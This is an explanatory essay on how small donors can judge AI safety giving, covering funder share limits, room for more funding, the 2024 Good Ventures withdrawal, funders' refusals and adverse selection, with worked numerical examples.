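When an organization limits the share of its funding that can come from one funder, an outside donation can increase that funder's grant only if the limit is what restricts the grant, the organization has room for more money, and the funder wants to give more. Suppose an organization needs $4 million, accepts at most half its funding from Coefficient, and has $1 million from other donors. Coefficient can give it $1 million, and another $1,000 from outside allows Coefficient to give another $1,000. If Coefficient wants to give only $700,000, the outside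 gift doesn't increase its grant. The gift also has no effect on the grant if other donors already provide $2 million, because Coefficient can then cover the rest.

Some limits are also less strict than they sound. An organization that would rather take 60% of its money from Coefficient than lay off staff doesn't have a firm 50% limit. When Coefficient's grant covers two or three years, an outside gift may not bring in any more Coefficient money until the next renewal. A small donor can ask the organization whether its main funder has offered more than the organization could accept, and when that funder will next decide on a grant.

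Unlocking money is worth more if the money would otherwise have gone unspent until Coefficient's staff had time to grant it. If that delay would have reduced the value of each unlocked dollar from 6 units to 4.8, a gift that unlocks an equal amount is worth 15.2 units per dollar instead of 14.

### Can outside donors do 2 to 5 times as much good?

Coefficient Giving claimed that it could point outside donors to grants worth 2 to 5 times Good Ventures' marginal dollar, and cited implicit matches as one reason. It also argued that Good Ventures declines to fund some excellent opportunities, that other funders can correct Coefficient's blind spots, and that the field has too little money.

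The lack of money in the field is a reason to give, but it doesn't support the multiplier. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reduce climate risks in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024. If this gap makes an outsider's dollar valuable, it also makes a dollar from Good Ventures valuable.

A donor could do a lot of good by funding work that Coefficient has overlooked. Coefficient admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety funding, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting that work. But the claim is about grants that Coefficient recommends to other donors, which can't include work it has overlooked.

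A match can multiply the value of a gift only if the organization does more good per dollar than Good Ventures' marginal grant. Suppose a dollar at the organization does r times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, and each dollar donated leads Good Ventures to move a dollar there from its marginal grants. Each donated dollar is then worth 2r − 1 times Good Ventures' marginal dollar. The match adds nothing if r is 1. A multiplier of 2 requires an r of 1.5, and a multiplier of 5 requires an r of 3.

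Good Ventures' limits on what it funds are probably the best support for the claim. Coefficient gives conservative AI policy groups as an example of organizations that may not suit Good Ventures, and Lightcone may be another. Eli Rose, who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote in late 2024 that Good Ventures had left this area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to continue its support. Rose thought many people who shared Lightcone's goals and approach could reasonably consider it one of their best options. But he guessed that the value of extra money fell more steeply there than at many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10, a number he called "very made-up". Coefficient may be able to find grants worth 2 to 5 times its margin among organizations like these, but it has not published the calculation.

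Coefficient was recruiting wealthy donors when it made the claim, so it had an interest in making the opportunities sound attractive. It was already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and it offered new ones a portfolio of grants chosen for them, which small donors don't get. The estimate also predates the large increase in AI safety funding in 2026. More money for Good Ventures' grants may have lowered the value of its marginal dollar, which would raise the multiplier, but other large donors may have taken some of the best opportunities.

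A small donor therefore can't apply the multiplier to every organization that Good Ventures doesn't fund. Suppose that at one in three of the organizations a donor might choose, a dollar is worth 3 times as much as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, and at the others it is worth half as much. A donor who can't tell them apart would get an average multiplier of about 1.3.

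## How much more money can an AI safety organization use well?

An organization's room for more funding is the amount it could use well beyond what it will get anyway. GiveWell argued that a charity can run an outstanding program and still have no room for more funding. For example, the surgery charity Smile Train seemed short of skilled surgeons, so more money wouldn't have bought many more operations.

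### How GiveWell estimates it

In late 2009, GiveWell began asking charities what they would do at several levels of total funding, which let it check later whether they had done it. Restricting a gift to one program doesn't guarantee that the program ends up with more money, because the charity can move its own unrestricted money out of that program.

GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) starts with everything a charity believes it could use productively over the next three years. GiveWell subtracts the money the charity already has and the money it will probably get without GiveWell's recommendation. It then divides the remaining gap by program and estimates how much good each part would do. These are some of the gaps, with giving cash directly to very poor households counted as 1:

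| What the money would pay for | Gap | Good per dollar | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium: preventive medicine in four countries | $36M | 17 | High |
| Helen Keller International: vitamin A in Cameroon | $1.8M | 17 | High |
| Helen Keller International: vitamin A in more of Kenya | $1.5M | 13 | High |
| Deworm the World: treatment in India in 2022 | $1.7M | 100 | Lower |
| GiveDirectly: cash transfers | over $450M | 1 | Lower |

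Deworming in India scored far higher than anything else, but GiveWell gave it lower priority because Deworm the World already had enough in reserve to cover the work. Another donation wouldn't have changed its plans in the next year. GiveDirectly could have used by far the most additional money, but a dollar there did the least good. An estimate of how much more money an organization can use therefore means little without a minimum value per dollar. GiveWell later counted only opportunities above its own funding bar, which totaled about $200 million in 2020.

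### A $10,000 gift and a pending $2 million grant

Suppose an AI safety organization spends $4 million a year and has $2 million in reserve, enough for six months. It expects $3.4 million next year from its regular donors. It has three plans for any further money:

| Plan | Cost | Units of good per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all its current staff | $600,000 | 15 |
| Hire five more researchers | $800,000 | 9 |
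| Run larger experiments | $1,000,000 | 4 |

A large funder is considering a grant of $2 million. If the funder says no and the organization has to cut staff, a $10,000 gift helps keep them and does 150,000 units of good. If the funder says yes, the grant covers the first two plans and $600,000 of the third, so the gift goes to the experiments and does 40,000 units of good. With a 70% chance of the grant, the gift is worth 73,000 units on average, ignoring any cut the funder makes in response.

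If the donor could do 60,000 units of good elsewhere, giving now is the better choice. Waiting for the funder's decision is even better if the staff can wait too. The donor can then give to this organization if the grant falls through and elsewhere if it doesn't, which does an average of 87,000 units of good.

Without the grant, however, the organization could cover the missing $600,000 from its reserves and keep all its staff. The remaining reserves would cover about four months' costs, and the gift would add slightly less than a day. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the organization later runs out of money and has to cut staff after all, and that otherwise it eventually spends the gift on experiments. The gift is then worth 62,000 units if the grant doesn't come through. Given a 70% chance that it does, the gift is worth about 47,000 units on average, so the donor should now give elsewhere.

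### Why this is harder in AI safety

Malaria Consortium could list the countries where it would use the money and what each would cost. AI safety organizations mostly spend money on staff. If a researcher costs $160,000 a year, a $10,000 donation isn't enough to hire one, but it has roughly a one in sixteen chance of completing a salary. The organization would still have to find a good researcher, and it may be as short of them as Smile Train was of surgeons.

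An AI safety organization can nearly always use more computing power, so a large compute budget shows that there is room for more money, but not how much good the last experiment it funds would do.

Expected income is also hard to forecast because the same event could hurt several funders at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose most of their value within two years, and one person he consulted would have guessed more than 10%. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of money invested in AI. If so, an organization that gets half its income from SFF and half from Coefficient is less secure than it looks and has good reason to hold larger reserves.

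### Why good organizations still have gaps

In a May 2026 recruiting post, Coefficient blamed unspent money on a shortage of grantmakers. This puzzled the blogger Scott Alexander, an occasional SFF recommender, who replied that five organizations could each absorb another $10 million: METR, MATS, Palisade Research (which studies dangerous AI capabilities), Apollo Research (which tests AI models) and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

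Alexander thought the extra spending would do more good than harm even by Coefficient's own standards. He wrote that SFF takes on temporary grantmakers, gives them a month or two, and moves millions to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that if this is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

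Alexander also asked why Coefficient couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted such jobs. Another Coefficient grantmaker had told him that candidates needed about six years of experience. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, didn't fully agree. He had hired several generalists near the start of their careers, and they had moved a lot of money within 18 months. But Coefficient could hire only a limited number of them before it needed more managers.

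Muehlhauser also gave the four reasons why a good grantee might still be short of money: it wants other funders, its further plans don't meet Coefficient's bar, its need arose after its last grant, or Coefficient's staff have not yet got to its request. He guessed that these reasons explained many of SFF's grants to organizations Coefficient also supports. In some other cases he knew something unfavorable about a grantee, and he wondered whether SFF's recommenders would have made the same choice with more time.

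He also expected most of his team's new staff time to go to identifying gaps in the field, designing organizations to fill them, and finding founders. Coefficient has listed many such gaps, including technology for verifying AI treaties and better reporting of AI incidents. Starting an organization this way takes far more time per dollar granted than renewing a grant to METR, and small donors can't give to it until it exists.

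Alexander's examples and Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers can therefore both be real. His five groups could absorb a total of $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient expected to grant for AI this year. Even if Coefficient had funded them all, it would still have had to do most of its search for new projects. SFF's method is also harder than Alexander's dilemma suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in SFF's 2026 round, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on a round with over 200 applications, or about nine minutes on each. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours and still felt "starved for time".

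Muehlhauser's four reasons have very different implications for someone with $10,000 to give. The most encouraging for a small donor is that the organization is looking for other funders, because then its funding gap is no sign that its plans are weak. The gift may pay for something Coefficient would have been willing to fund, and Muehlhauser said that money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's.

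If the organization's further plans are below Coefficient's bar, the case for giving is much weaker. Alexander asked only that the money do more good than harm, and a plan that does 1 unit of good per dollar passes that test even when Coefficient's marginal grant does 6. GiveDirectly's $450 million gap was an example of plans that do good but fall below a funder's bar. A donor who gives anyway is betting that a funder that has examined the plans misjudged them.

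If the need arose after the last grant, the gift mainly gets the organization its money sooner. This matters a lot if the organization has found an excellent candidate who will otherwise take another job, and much less if it wants a larger office.

While an organization waits for a decision on a grant request, the value of a donation depends mostly on the organization's reserves. A group with enough money for a year can wait, but one with enough for six weeks may start losing staff even if Coefficient eventually approves the grant. Larger gifts sometimes cover the wait. For example, Manifund lists $150,000 in bridge funding from one of its regrantors, Joel Becker, to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney.

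Outsiders usually can't tell which of the four reasons applies. One participant in the discussion suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which reason applied to each of its applicants. Small donors could use the same information.

### What funders would pay for next

SFF has twice published what it would have done with more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) took the value curves that recommenders had drawn for each applicant and simulated adding $5 million or $10 million to a round of $19.86 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) did the same for an extra $5 million or $15 million on top of $34.92 million. Some of the results:

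| | 2024: extra $5M | 2024: extra $10M | 2025: extra $5M | 2025: extra $15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $0 | $120,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Palisade Research | $250,000 | $410,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| MATS | $220,000 | $440,000 | $90,000 | $220,000 |
| FAR.AI | $110,000 | $260,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $320,000 | $640,000 | $90,000 | $290,000 |

SFF left out amounts that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of the organization's request, so a zero may represent a small amount.

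If SFF had distributed $15 million more in 2025, METR, Palisade, MATS and Tarbell would together have received about $2.3 million of it, including $380,000 for Tarbell. Alexander thought the same four could absorb $40 million. Both figures can be right, because an organization can have room for far more money than its share of the extra $15 million. SFF's recommenders stop adding to one organization when the next dollar looks better spent on another, and they would have spread the extra money across more than 50 recipients.

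The $5 million columns are more useful to a small donor because they show where the first extra dollars would have gone. In 2025, the biosecurity group SecureBio would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and $990,000 of the next $10 million. This suggests that the recommenders saw an urgent but limited need at SecureBio and a longer list of fairly good uses at METR. However, SFF changed how it weighted the recommenders after the first $5 million, which could explain part of the difference.

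Todd, one of the 2024 recommenders, warned that their list wasn't very reliable because they had thought less about grants they didn't expect to make. The lists also go out of date quickly. METR's figure rose tenfold in a year, though the simulated budget also grew.

There seems to be no such list for 2026. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have been happy to see his choices get "vastly more money" than the round had, but he didn't say how much each should get. Some small donors can learn more through Lightcone Commons. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invites anyone with a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in a round to join. They can read the applications and simulate where their money would go before committing any of it.

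The LTFF was more open about small grants. In August 2023 it published invented but representative examples of what it would fund depending on how much it raised over six months. With $1 million, it might pay a physics PhD student $7,500 to spend four months switching to AI safety. With $5 million, it could also spend $15,000 translating a series of blog posts into Spanish. With $10 million, it might spend $2,000 to send a student to a conference with a paper that the fund's managers didn't find especially valuable. The managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and a shortage of money had raised the passing score from 2.5 to 2.9. *The grant decision boundary*, from December 2024, described grants the LTFF had narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for independent safety research.

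### What to ask an organization

GiveWell almost never met a charity that said it had enough money, so "Could you use more?" is a poor question. These are better:

| Question | What the answer shows |
|---|---|
| How much will you have next year without new donors, and how much of it have funders promised in writing? | Where the gift would fall in the organization's list of plans |
| What would you do with another $50,000, $500,000 or $5 million? | How quickly the value of extra money falls. "More of the same" at every level suggests that nobody has planned for it |
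| If you raised 20% less than you hope to, what would you cut? | Whether the gift protects work or only adds to reserves |
| Do you have candidates you would hire tomorrow? | Whether money or people are holding the organization back |
| Which grants are pending, and when will you hear? | Whether it is worth waiting to give |
| Has your main funder considered this plan, and what did it decide? | Which of Muehlhauser's reasons applies |
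| What did you plan to do with extra money last year, and did you do it? | How far to trust the other answers |

Answering these questions well takes staff time, and an organization can't spend an afternoon on every $1,000 gift. Its latest fundraising appeal may already contain much of the information. If a donor can ask only one question, the one about pending grants is probably best, because the answer is short and can change the value of the gift by a factor of several.

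## Why do large funders turn down some AI safety organizations?

An organization that a large funder turns down often doesn't know why. The funder may have doubted the quality of its work, disliked its strategy, or had nobody free to evaluate it. Someone involved in the decision may have had a conflict of interest. The donor who supplies the funder's money may not want to support that kind of work, or may expect the grant to cause trouble.

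### Doubts about the work and about the strategy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, including a licensing system with independent audits. In about two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and got safety improvements into three draft bills. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

A former employee who wrote about the closure admitted that CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about its direction, which contributed to two members of the founding team leaving early. The employee first assumed that funders were simply against advocacy, but gave CAIP's own failings more weight after several people who knew the funders pointed to them.

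The employee still thought that funders had set the bar for advocacy too high. They estimated that less than 3% of AI safety money paid for direct advocacy, and that the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. The 3% figure is very rough, as the employee's 90% confidence interval was 1% to 15%.

Funders have reasons to be stricter with advocacy than with research. A failed research project mostly wastes money, while bad advocacy can entrench a flawed law or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. It can also use up politicians' attention. CAIP's director estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one poor meeting could take up all of it. The former employee replied that a good meeting leaves people more interested in AI, which helps the next group that asks for their time.

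At least two large funders did support advocacy. SFF backed CAIP more than once, and Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. This suggests that doubts about CAIP in particular mattered a good deal. But a funder could also have liked the other group's broad agenda and disliked CAIP's licensing plan, and it would then have refused CAIP however well it was run. (Legal limits on lobbying also keep some foundations' money away from such groups.)

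### Staff time and conflicts of interest

ACX Grants, a program run by Scott Alexander, is much smaller than Coefficient but unusually frank about why it rejects applications. It funded 42 of 654 applications in its 2025 round, or about 6%. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), many of the others had great ideas, but sometimes the program couldn't investigate an idea deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting it, there were "complicated conflicts of interest", or there wasn't enough money.

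A funder's shortage of staff time can end quickly once it hires. In December 2024, Benjamin Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably giving too little to technical safety nonprofits such as FAR.AI, partly because it had struggled to hire people for that area. In 2025, FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments, with Coefficient among its main supporters.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in such a small field. The evaluators confirmed for the first round of Lightcone Commons included MIRI's president, MIRI's co-founder, Epoch AI's chief strategy officer and the head of Lightcone Infrastructure. All of them have ties to organizations that depend on donations. A funder that keeps such evaluators from judging their friends' applications avoids favoritism but may lose the people who know those applicants best.

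### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

The best-documented refusals in AI safety came from a donor's decision to fund fewer areas. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. The affected work made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that expanding into so many areas had "stretched us too thin", and that it wanted to concentrate on work its leaders believed in more and had time to engage with.

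Good Ventures said the decision to drop some grantees was "not reflective of the value of their work". It also said that it was very likely leaving good opportunities to other donors, and that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision.

Dustin Moskovitz explained the cuts further in a long forum discussion, also titled *An update from Good Ventures*. He wrote that they fell on areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". Every area took some of his energy and attention, which he considered more limited than his money, and he was less willing to give them to areas he wasn't convinced were important. Hiring more grantmakers wouldn't have solved this, because the shortage was of his and Cari Tuna's own attention.

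Grantmaking also hurt Moskovitz's reputation. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a group for work unrelated to Chesa Boudin, who later became San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The group went on to support Boudin, and many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, who hadn't voted for him. Moskovitz had once proposed endowing an independent organization to make the more unusual grants. His team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for whatever it funded, and he thinks they were right.

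He also had objections that had little to do with what other people thought. He no longer wanted to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform". Giving anonymously might have protected him from the anger over Boudin, but it wouldn't have addressed this objection.

That remark came out of a dispute about the rationality community, a network of people interested in better reasoning, many of whom work on AI risk and write on LessWrong. Its members try to judge an idea separately from the holder's other views, which they call decoupling. Moskovitz thought this made room for people with fringe opinions. He accepted that he couldn't control the community's norms, but wrote, "I can control whether I fuel it".

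Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected that the new policy worked like a blacklist of methods and associations. He wanted Good Ventures to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, which both men considered a priority. Moskovitz answered that he had first tried to reject individual grants, but couldn't tell in advance which ones he would regret. He couldn't get to know every grantee, and he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave every decision to its staff. Excluding a whole category saved him that work, but it also meant turning away groups he might have liked.

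Moskovitz saw value in research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. But he worried that it would make people think AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, and that this misunderstanding would harm the whole field. He asked readers not to reduce his reasons to "PR risk", and withdrew an earlier comment that had seemed to agree with that description.

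### Who was affected, and how much

Good Ventures' announcement didn't name the areas it was leaving. Six months later, Todd listed the AI-related work that he believed it had stopped funding:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation;
- problems that could remain even if AI systems did what people wanted, such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive growth;
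- the rationality community, including LessWrong, Lightcone and MIRI;
- outreach to high-school students, such as the program Non-trivial, which had a $1 million funding gap.

Todd also listed work that Good Ventures was funding only partly or not at all for other reasons. For example, many think tanks outside the US didn't want to appear influenced by an American organization.

He guessed that many of the groups on his lists had access to only about 25% of the philanthropic money in the field. He estimated that in the latest SFF round, these groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as Good Ventures' bar. If Good Ventures would fund anything that did at least 6 units of good per dollar, SFF would require between 9 and 18. SFF would therefore turn down a group that did 8, even though that group would have met Good Ventures' bar if it had been eligible. A small donor's money would do a third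 more good per dollar there than a grant that just met Good Ventures' bar.

These were one SFF recommender's guesses, in a post encouraging people to donate. The 25% is close to the 28% that funders other than Coefficient provided in 2025, by Manifund's count. For 2026, their share rises to 46%, or roughly $850 million, up from $157 million. But much of that increase rests on uncertain estimates, and not all of the money is open to the groups on Todd's list. For example, the OpenAI Foundation seems unlikely to support MIRI, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

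SFF was the main alternative in 2025, but it couldn't replace Good Ventures. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted 89 organizations that SFF recommended for funding that year. They shared about $35 million, an average of roughly $390,000 each.

### What happened to the affected groups

Good Ventures reversed some of its exclusions after just over a year. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. The change was partial, since Coefficient Giving said a day later that some conservative policy groups might not suit Good Ventures.

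Rethink Priorities, which researches animal welfare among other subjects, had to look for money in the meantime. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, one of its staff estimated that it had lost significant funding for its work on digital sentience. It had raised some replacement funding, but nobody had made a long-term commitment. Its work on insects did better because the Navigation Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, agreed to support it through 2026.

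**Lightcone** had begun to lose support before the 2024 announcement. Open Philanthropy had recommended $4.5 million over two years in two earlier grants (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*). In 2023 it recommended another $2.96 million over two years (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)*). Most of this was for LessWrong, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

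That other work included Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka had set up to help more donors give to the field. He says that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him it wouldn't fund anything except LessWrong, without asking what Lightspeed would cost. So Open Philanthropy had turned down part of Lightcone's work a year before Good Ventures ruled out the rest. Habryka conceded that it wasn't crazy to think Jaan Tallinn was better placed to fund Lightspeed. Moskovitz wrote that he also wanted more funders and was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged efforts to bring them in.

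Lightcone survived on donations, though it had to postpone a $1 million interest payment on its Berkeley conference center from 2024 to 2025. Not counting that payment, it used about $2.1 million in donations in 2025 and expected to need about $2 million in 2026, so it doesn't seem to have shrunk much over that year.

**MIRI** was under much less pressure because it had savings. Open Philanthropy had given it $3.75 million over three years in 2017, followed by the grants of 2019 and 2020. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 let it go six years without a fundraiser. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) reported just over two years of reserves, but MIRI was unsure how funders would see its move from technical research to public warnings about AI. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, similar to recent years, and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026.

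MIRI's 2025 fundraiser also drew 195 first-time donors out of roughly 350, although the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money. In 2026, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, more than any single grant Open Philanthropy had announced for it up to 2020.

In July 2026, Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round with Tallinn and Moskovitz as funders. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders put in the same amount. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million in the first round, and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. Lightcone Commons' first recommendations were due around October 23.

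Under the rules in *Lightcone Commons*, each funder controls their own money and can't block anyone else's grants. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If Tallinn had a budget of $10 million and Moskovitz had $5 million, Tallinn would pay $100,000 and Moskovitz $50,000 toward a $150,000 project they both wanted. If Moskovitz didn't want it, Tallinn could still fund it but would have to pay the full $150,000.

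In 2024 Moskovitz wrote that he might return to the idea of funding an independent grantmaker in a few years if the field still lacked other large donors. His money for SFF and Lightcone Commons comes close to that, and it may now reach groups that Good Ventures had excluded if he follows evaluators who like them.

### Why controversy costs a large funder more

Carl Shulman described the general problem in 2016, in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*. A foundation that expects to give away billions has a lot to lose from a scandal. A controversial grant can take up its leaders' time, damage its relationships or make it harder to hire. If the damage grows with the amount the foundation will give in future, a grant that would be a good choice for a small funder can be a mistake for a large one.

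Suppose a $100,000 grant does 10 units of good per dollar, or 1 million units in total. It also has a 1% chance of causing a controversy that destroys 1% of the good from the funder's later grants, which do 6 units per dollar.

| Funder's future giving | Expected loss from controversy | Net good from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 600 | 999,400 |
| $100 million | 60,000 | 940,000 |
| $10 billion | 6,000,000 | −5,000,000 |

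With these numbers, a funder should refuse the grant if it expects to give more than about $1.7 billion in the future, even though the work is equally good in every row.

A controversy can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the grant. Shulman warned that small donors still have to consider the risk to the wider movement. Suppose the controversy would also make a year of everyone's AI safety work 1% less effective. At $1.85 billion a year and 6 units per dollar, a 1% chance of this is an expected loss of about 1.1 million units, so the grant would do more harm than good no matter who made it.

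One participant in the 2024 discussion worried that new funders might care less than Good Ventures about the field's reputation. The participant cited FTX, whose founder's charitable fund had quickly paid for projects that made the whole field look bad. Refusing to fund a project may not protect a large funder's reputation. Moskovitz wrote that outsiders had associated him with FTX's founder even though they ran separate foundations.

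Other participants doubted that Good Ventures had cut the right things. One pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press was about work Good Ventures still funded. Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about how unusual ideas affect other donors, each relying on his own impressions of a few very rich people. Habryka argued that such ideas had attracted major donors such as Tallinn, McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so avoiding them could cost the field money. Moskovitz had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders and believed the unusual work was part of the reason.

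### Why funders explain so little

A funder that rightly turns down a group may still have good reasons not to explain why in public. If Coefficient wrote publicly that it doubted a group's leadership, the group might also lose other funders and job applicants. Grantmakers also learn some of what they know in confidence. Private explanations avoid part of this problem but take time. Spending twenty minutes on each of the 612 applicants that ACX Grants turned down would have taken about 200 hours.

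Another reason was that Moskovitz expected critics in the effective altruism community to use each detail he gave to start a new argument, so he chose to be "less legible". After answering questions for hours, he wrote that people kept misreading him and that it had probably been a mistake to speak up.

Moskovitz's silence about particular areas also made it harder for small donors to help fill the gaps. They asked for a list of the areas Good Ventures was leaving, but for months they had to rely on rumor and remarks from the groups affected. The list would have been short, and it needn't have criticized anyone, because Good Ventures had already said that the cuts weren't a judgment on the work. Moskovitz objected that a list would make people want to argue about exactly where each boundary lay.

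## Is a large funder's refusal a reason not to give?

If an AI safety group has no large funder, grantmakers with more time and better information than a small donor may already have considered it. They may have picked the strongest proposals and left a weaker set for small donors, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Suppose 100 groups apply to a large funder, and 30 of them are good. The funder accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones, so it supports 24 good groups and 7 poor ones. Only 6 of the 69 groups it declines are good, or about 9%.

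Suppose the funder won't consider 40 of the 100 for reasons unrelated to merit, as when Good Ventures stopped funding whole areas in 2024. About 12 of those 40 are good, which is still 30%. The funder assesses the other 60 and declines about 41, of which 9% are good. A donor who can't tell the excluded groups from the declined ones is choosing among 81 groups, about 19% of which are good.

Most donors look into a group before they give. Suppose a donor's research is much weaker than the funder's, and the donor approves 60% of good groups and 30% of poor ones. A good group does 15 units of good per dollar and a poor one does 1.

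| Why the group has no grant | Chance that it is good | Chance if the donor's research approves it | Units of good per dollar if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder assessed it and declined | 9% | 16% | 3.2 |
| The donor doesn't know | 19% | 32% | 5.5 |
| The funder excluded it without assessing it | 30% | 46% | 7.5 |

If the donor could get 6 units per dollar elsewhere, only the excluded group is worth supporting, so the reason for the refusal matters more than the refusal itself. But exclusion is not itself a reason to give, and the excluded group is still a riskier choice than one the funder picked, since 77% of the funder's picks are good.

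The table also assumes that the donor and the funder make unrelated mistakes, and that the donor's research is worth something. Scott Alexander had reason to doubt the value of his own research when he ran the first round of ACX Grants. He wrote in *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* that his five biology advisers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, but his own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15.

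### What funders know but don't publish

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes cases from Linch's grant assessments, mostly for the LTFF, with some details changed to protect the applicants. One academic proposed a line of safety research that looked new, but a scientist in a neighboring field told Linch that it was common there. Another applicant had received an earlier grant, produced no results, and not explained why. Sometimes Linch followed up a rumor and found serious problems, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data.

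A donor who read only the application would have missed all of this. Other funders or private donors later funded many of the projects on the list. Linch chose the cases partly for their interest, though, so they don't show how common such problems are. The LTFF turned projects down mainly because it didn't expect the results to justify the cost. Outsiders can reasonably disagree with that judgment, but they can't take into account facts they haven't been told.

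A funder's private doubts can also be wrong. Linch was worried about one applicant's history, but another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without checking as carefully. Linch later concluded that none of the worries had come true.

Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser had private doubts about some of SFF's grantees, so a grant from another large funder doesn't rule out a hidden problem. But he also wrote, in the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that he wasn't familiar with many of the groups in SFF's latest round, so the lack of a grant from his team is hardly evidence against those groups.

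### When funders copy each other

Several refusals are much stronger evidence against a group than one refusal if the funders decided independently. If a second funder, as accurate as the first, assesses the 69 declined groups and turns one down, the chance that the group is good falls from 9% to 2%. If the second funder only followed the first, the chance is still 9%.

Funders also give because they believe another funder has approved a project or would approve it. Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had paid for projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them and they could do it faster. The LTFF had already rejected several of those projects. Alexander noticed that he also relied on other funders' judgment. A partial grant from the technology billionaire Patrick Collison put an applicant at the top of his pile. Other applicants asked Alexander for any small amount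 so that they could tell richer funders he supported them.

Funders could avoid some of these mistakes by talking to each other. By August 2023, the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection made this hard for most applications. Austin Chen of Manifund said the organization had checked with other funders on only 2 of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them.

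Grantmakers and applicants disagree about what funders should tell each other. Linch would share the results of an investigation into someone's character, or an expert's view that the work wasn't new, but not the fact that a proposal fell below the LTFF's bar, since the next funder can judge the proposal for itself. One critic replied that funders should either make most such judgments public or drop them, because a private network can spread one person's opinion as if it were established fact. Small donors usually have no access to these conversations.

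### How declined projects turned out

No AI safety funder seems to have published a comparison of the projects it funded and the ones it declined. Medical research has several.

Decullier, Huot and Chapuis (2014), in *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme*, followed up 481 proposals from French hospitals after eight to ten years and got answers about 366. Of these, 90% of the projects the scheme had funded went ahead, compared with 40% of those it had declined. Among the projects that went ahead, funded and declined ones were about equally likely to lead to a publication (63% and 61%).

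These results suggest that a declined project that has since found support may be about as good as one that succeeded the first time. They don't show that choosing at random would have worked as well as the scheme did, because more than half of the declined projects that went ahead had found other money or won a grant from the same scheme in another year, and so had passed a second test. Publication is also weak evidence that research was useful.

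A Harvard award for early-career medical researchers had similar results. According to *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program*, 72% of the winners later got funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), compared with 58% of unsuccessful applicants. Both groups published at about the same rate. The award itself may have caused some of the difference in funding, so that difference may overstate how well the selectors predicted success.

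It also matters how narrowly a proposal failed. NIH panels discuss only the stronger applications in full. *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* covers first-time applicants whom NIH had turned down for a major research grant. About 54% of those whose proposals the panel had discussed eventually won funding for them, compared with 27% of the others.

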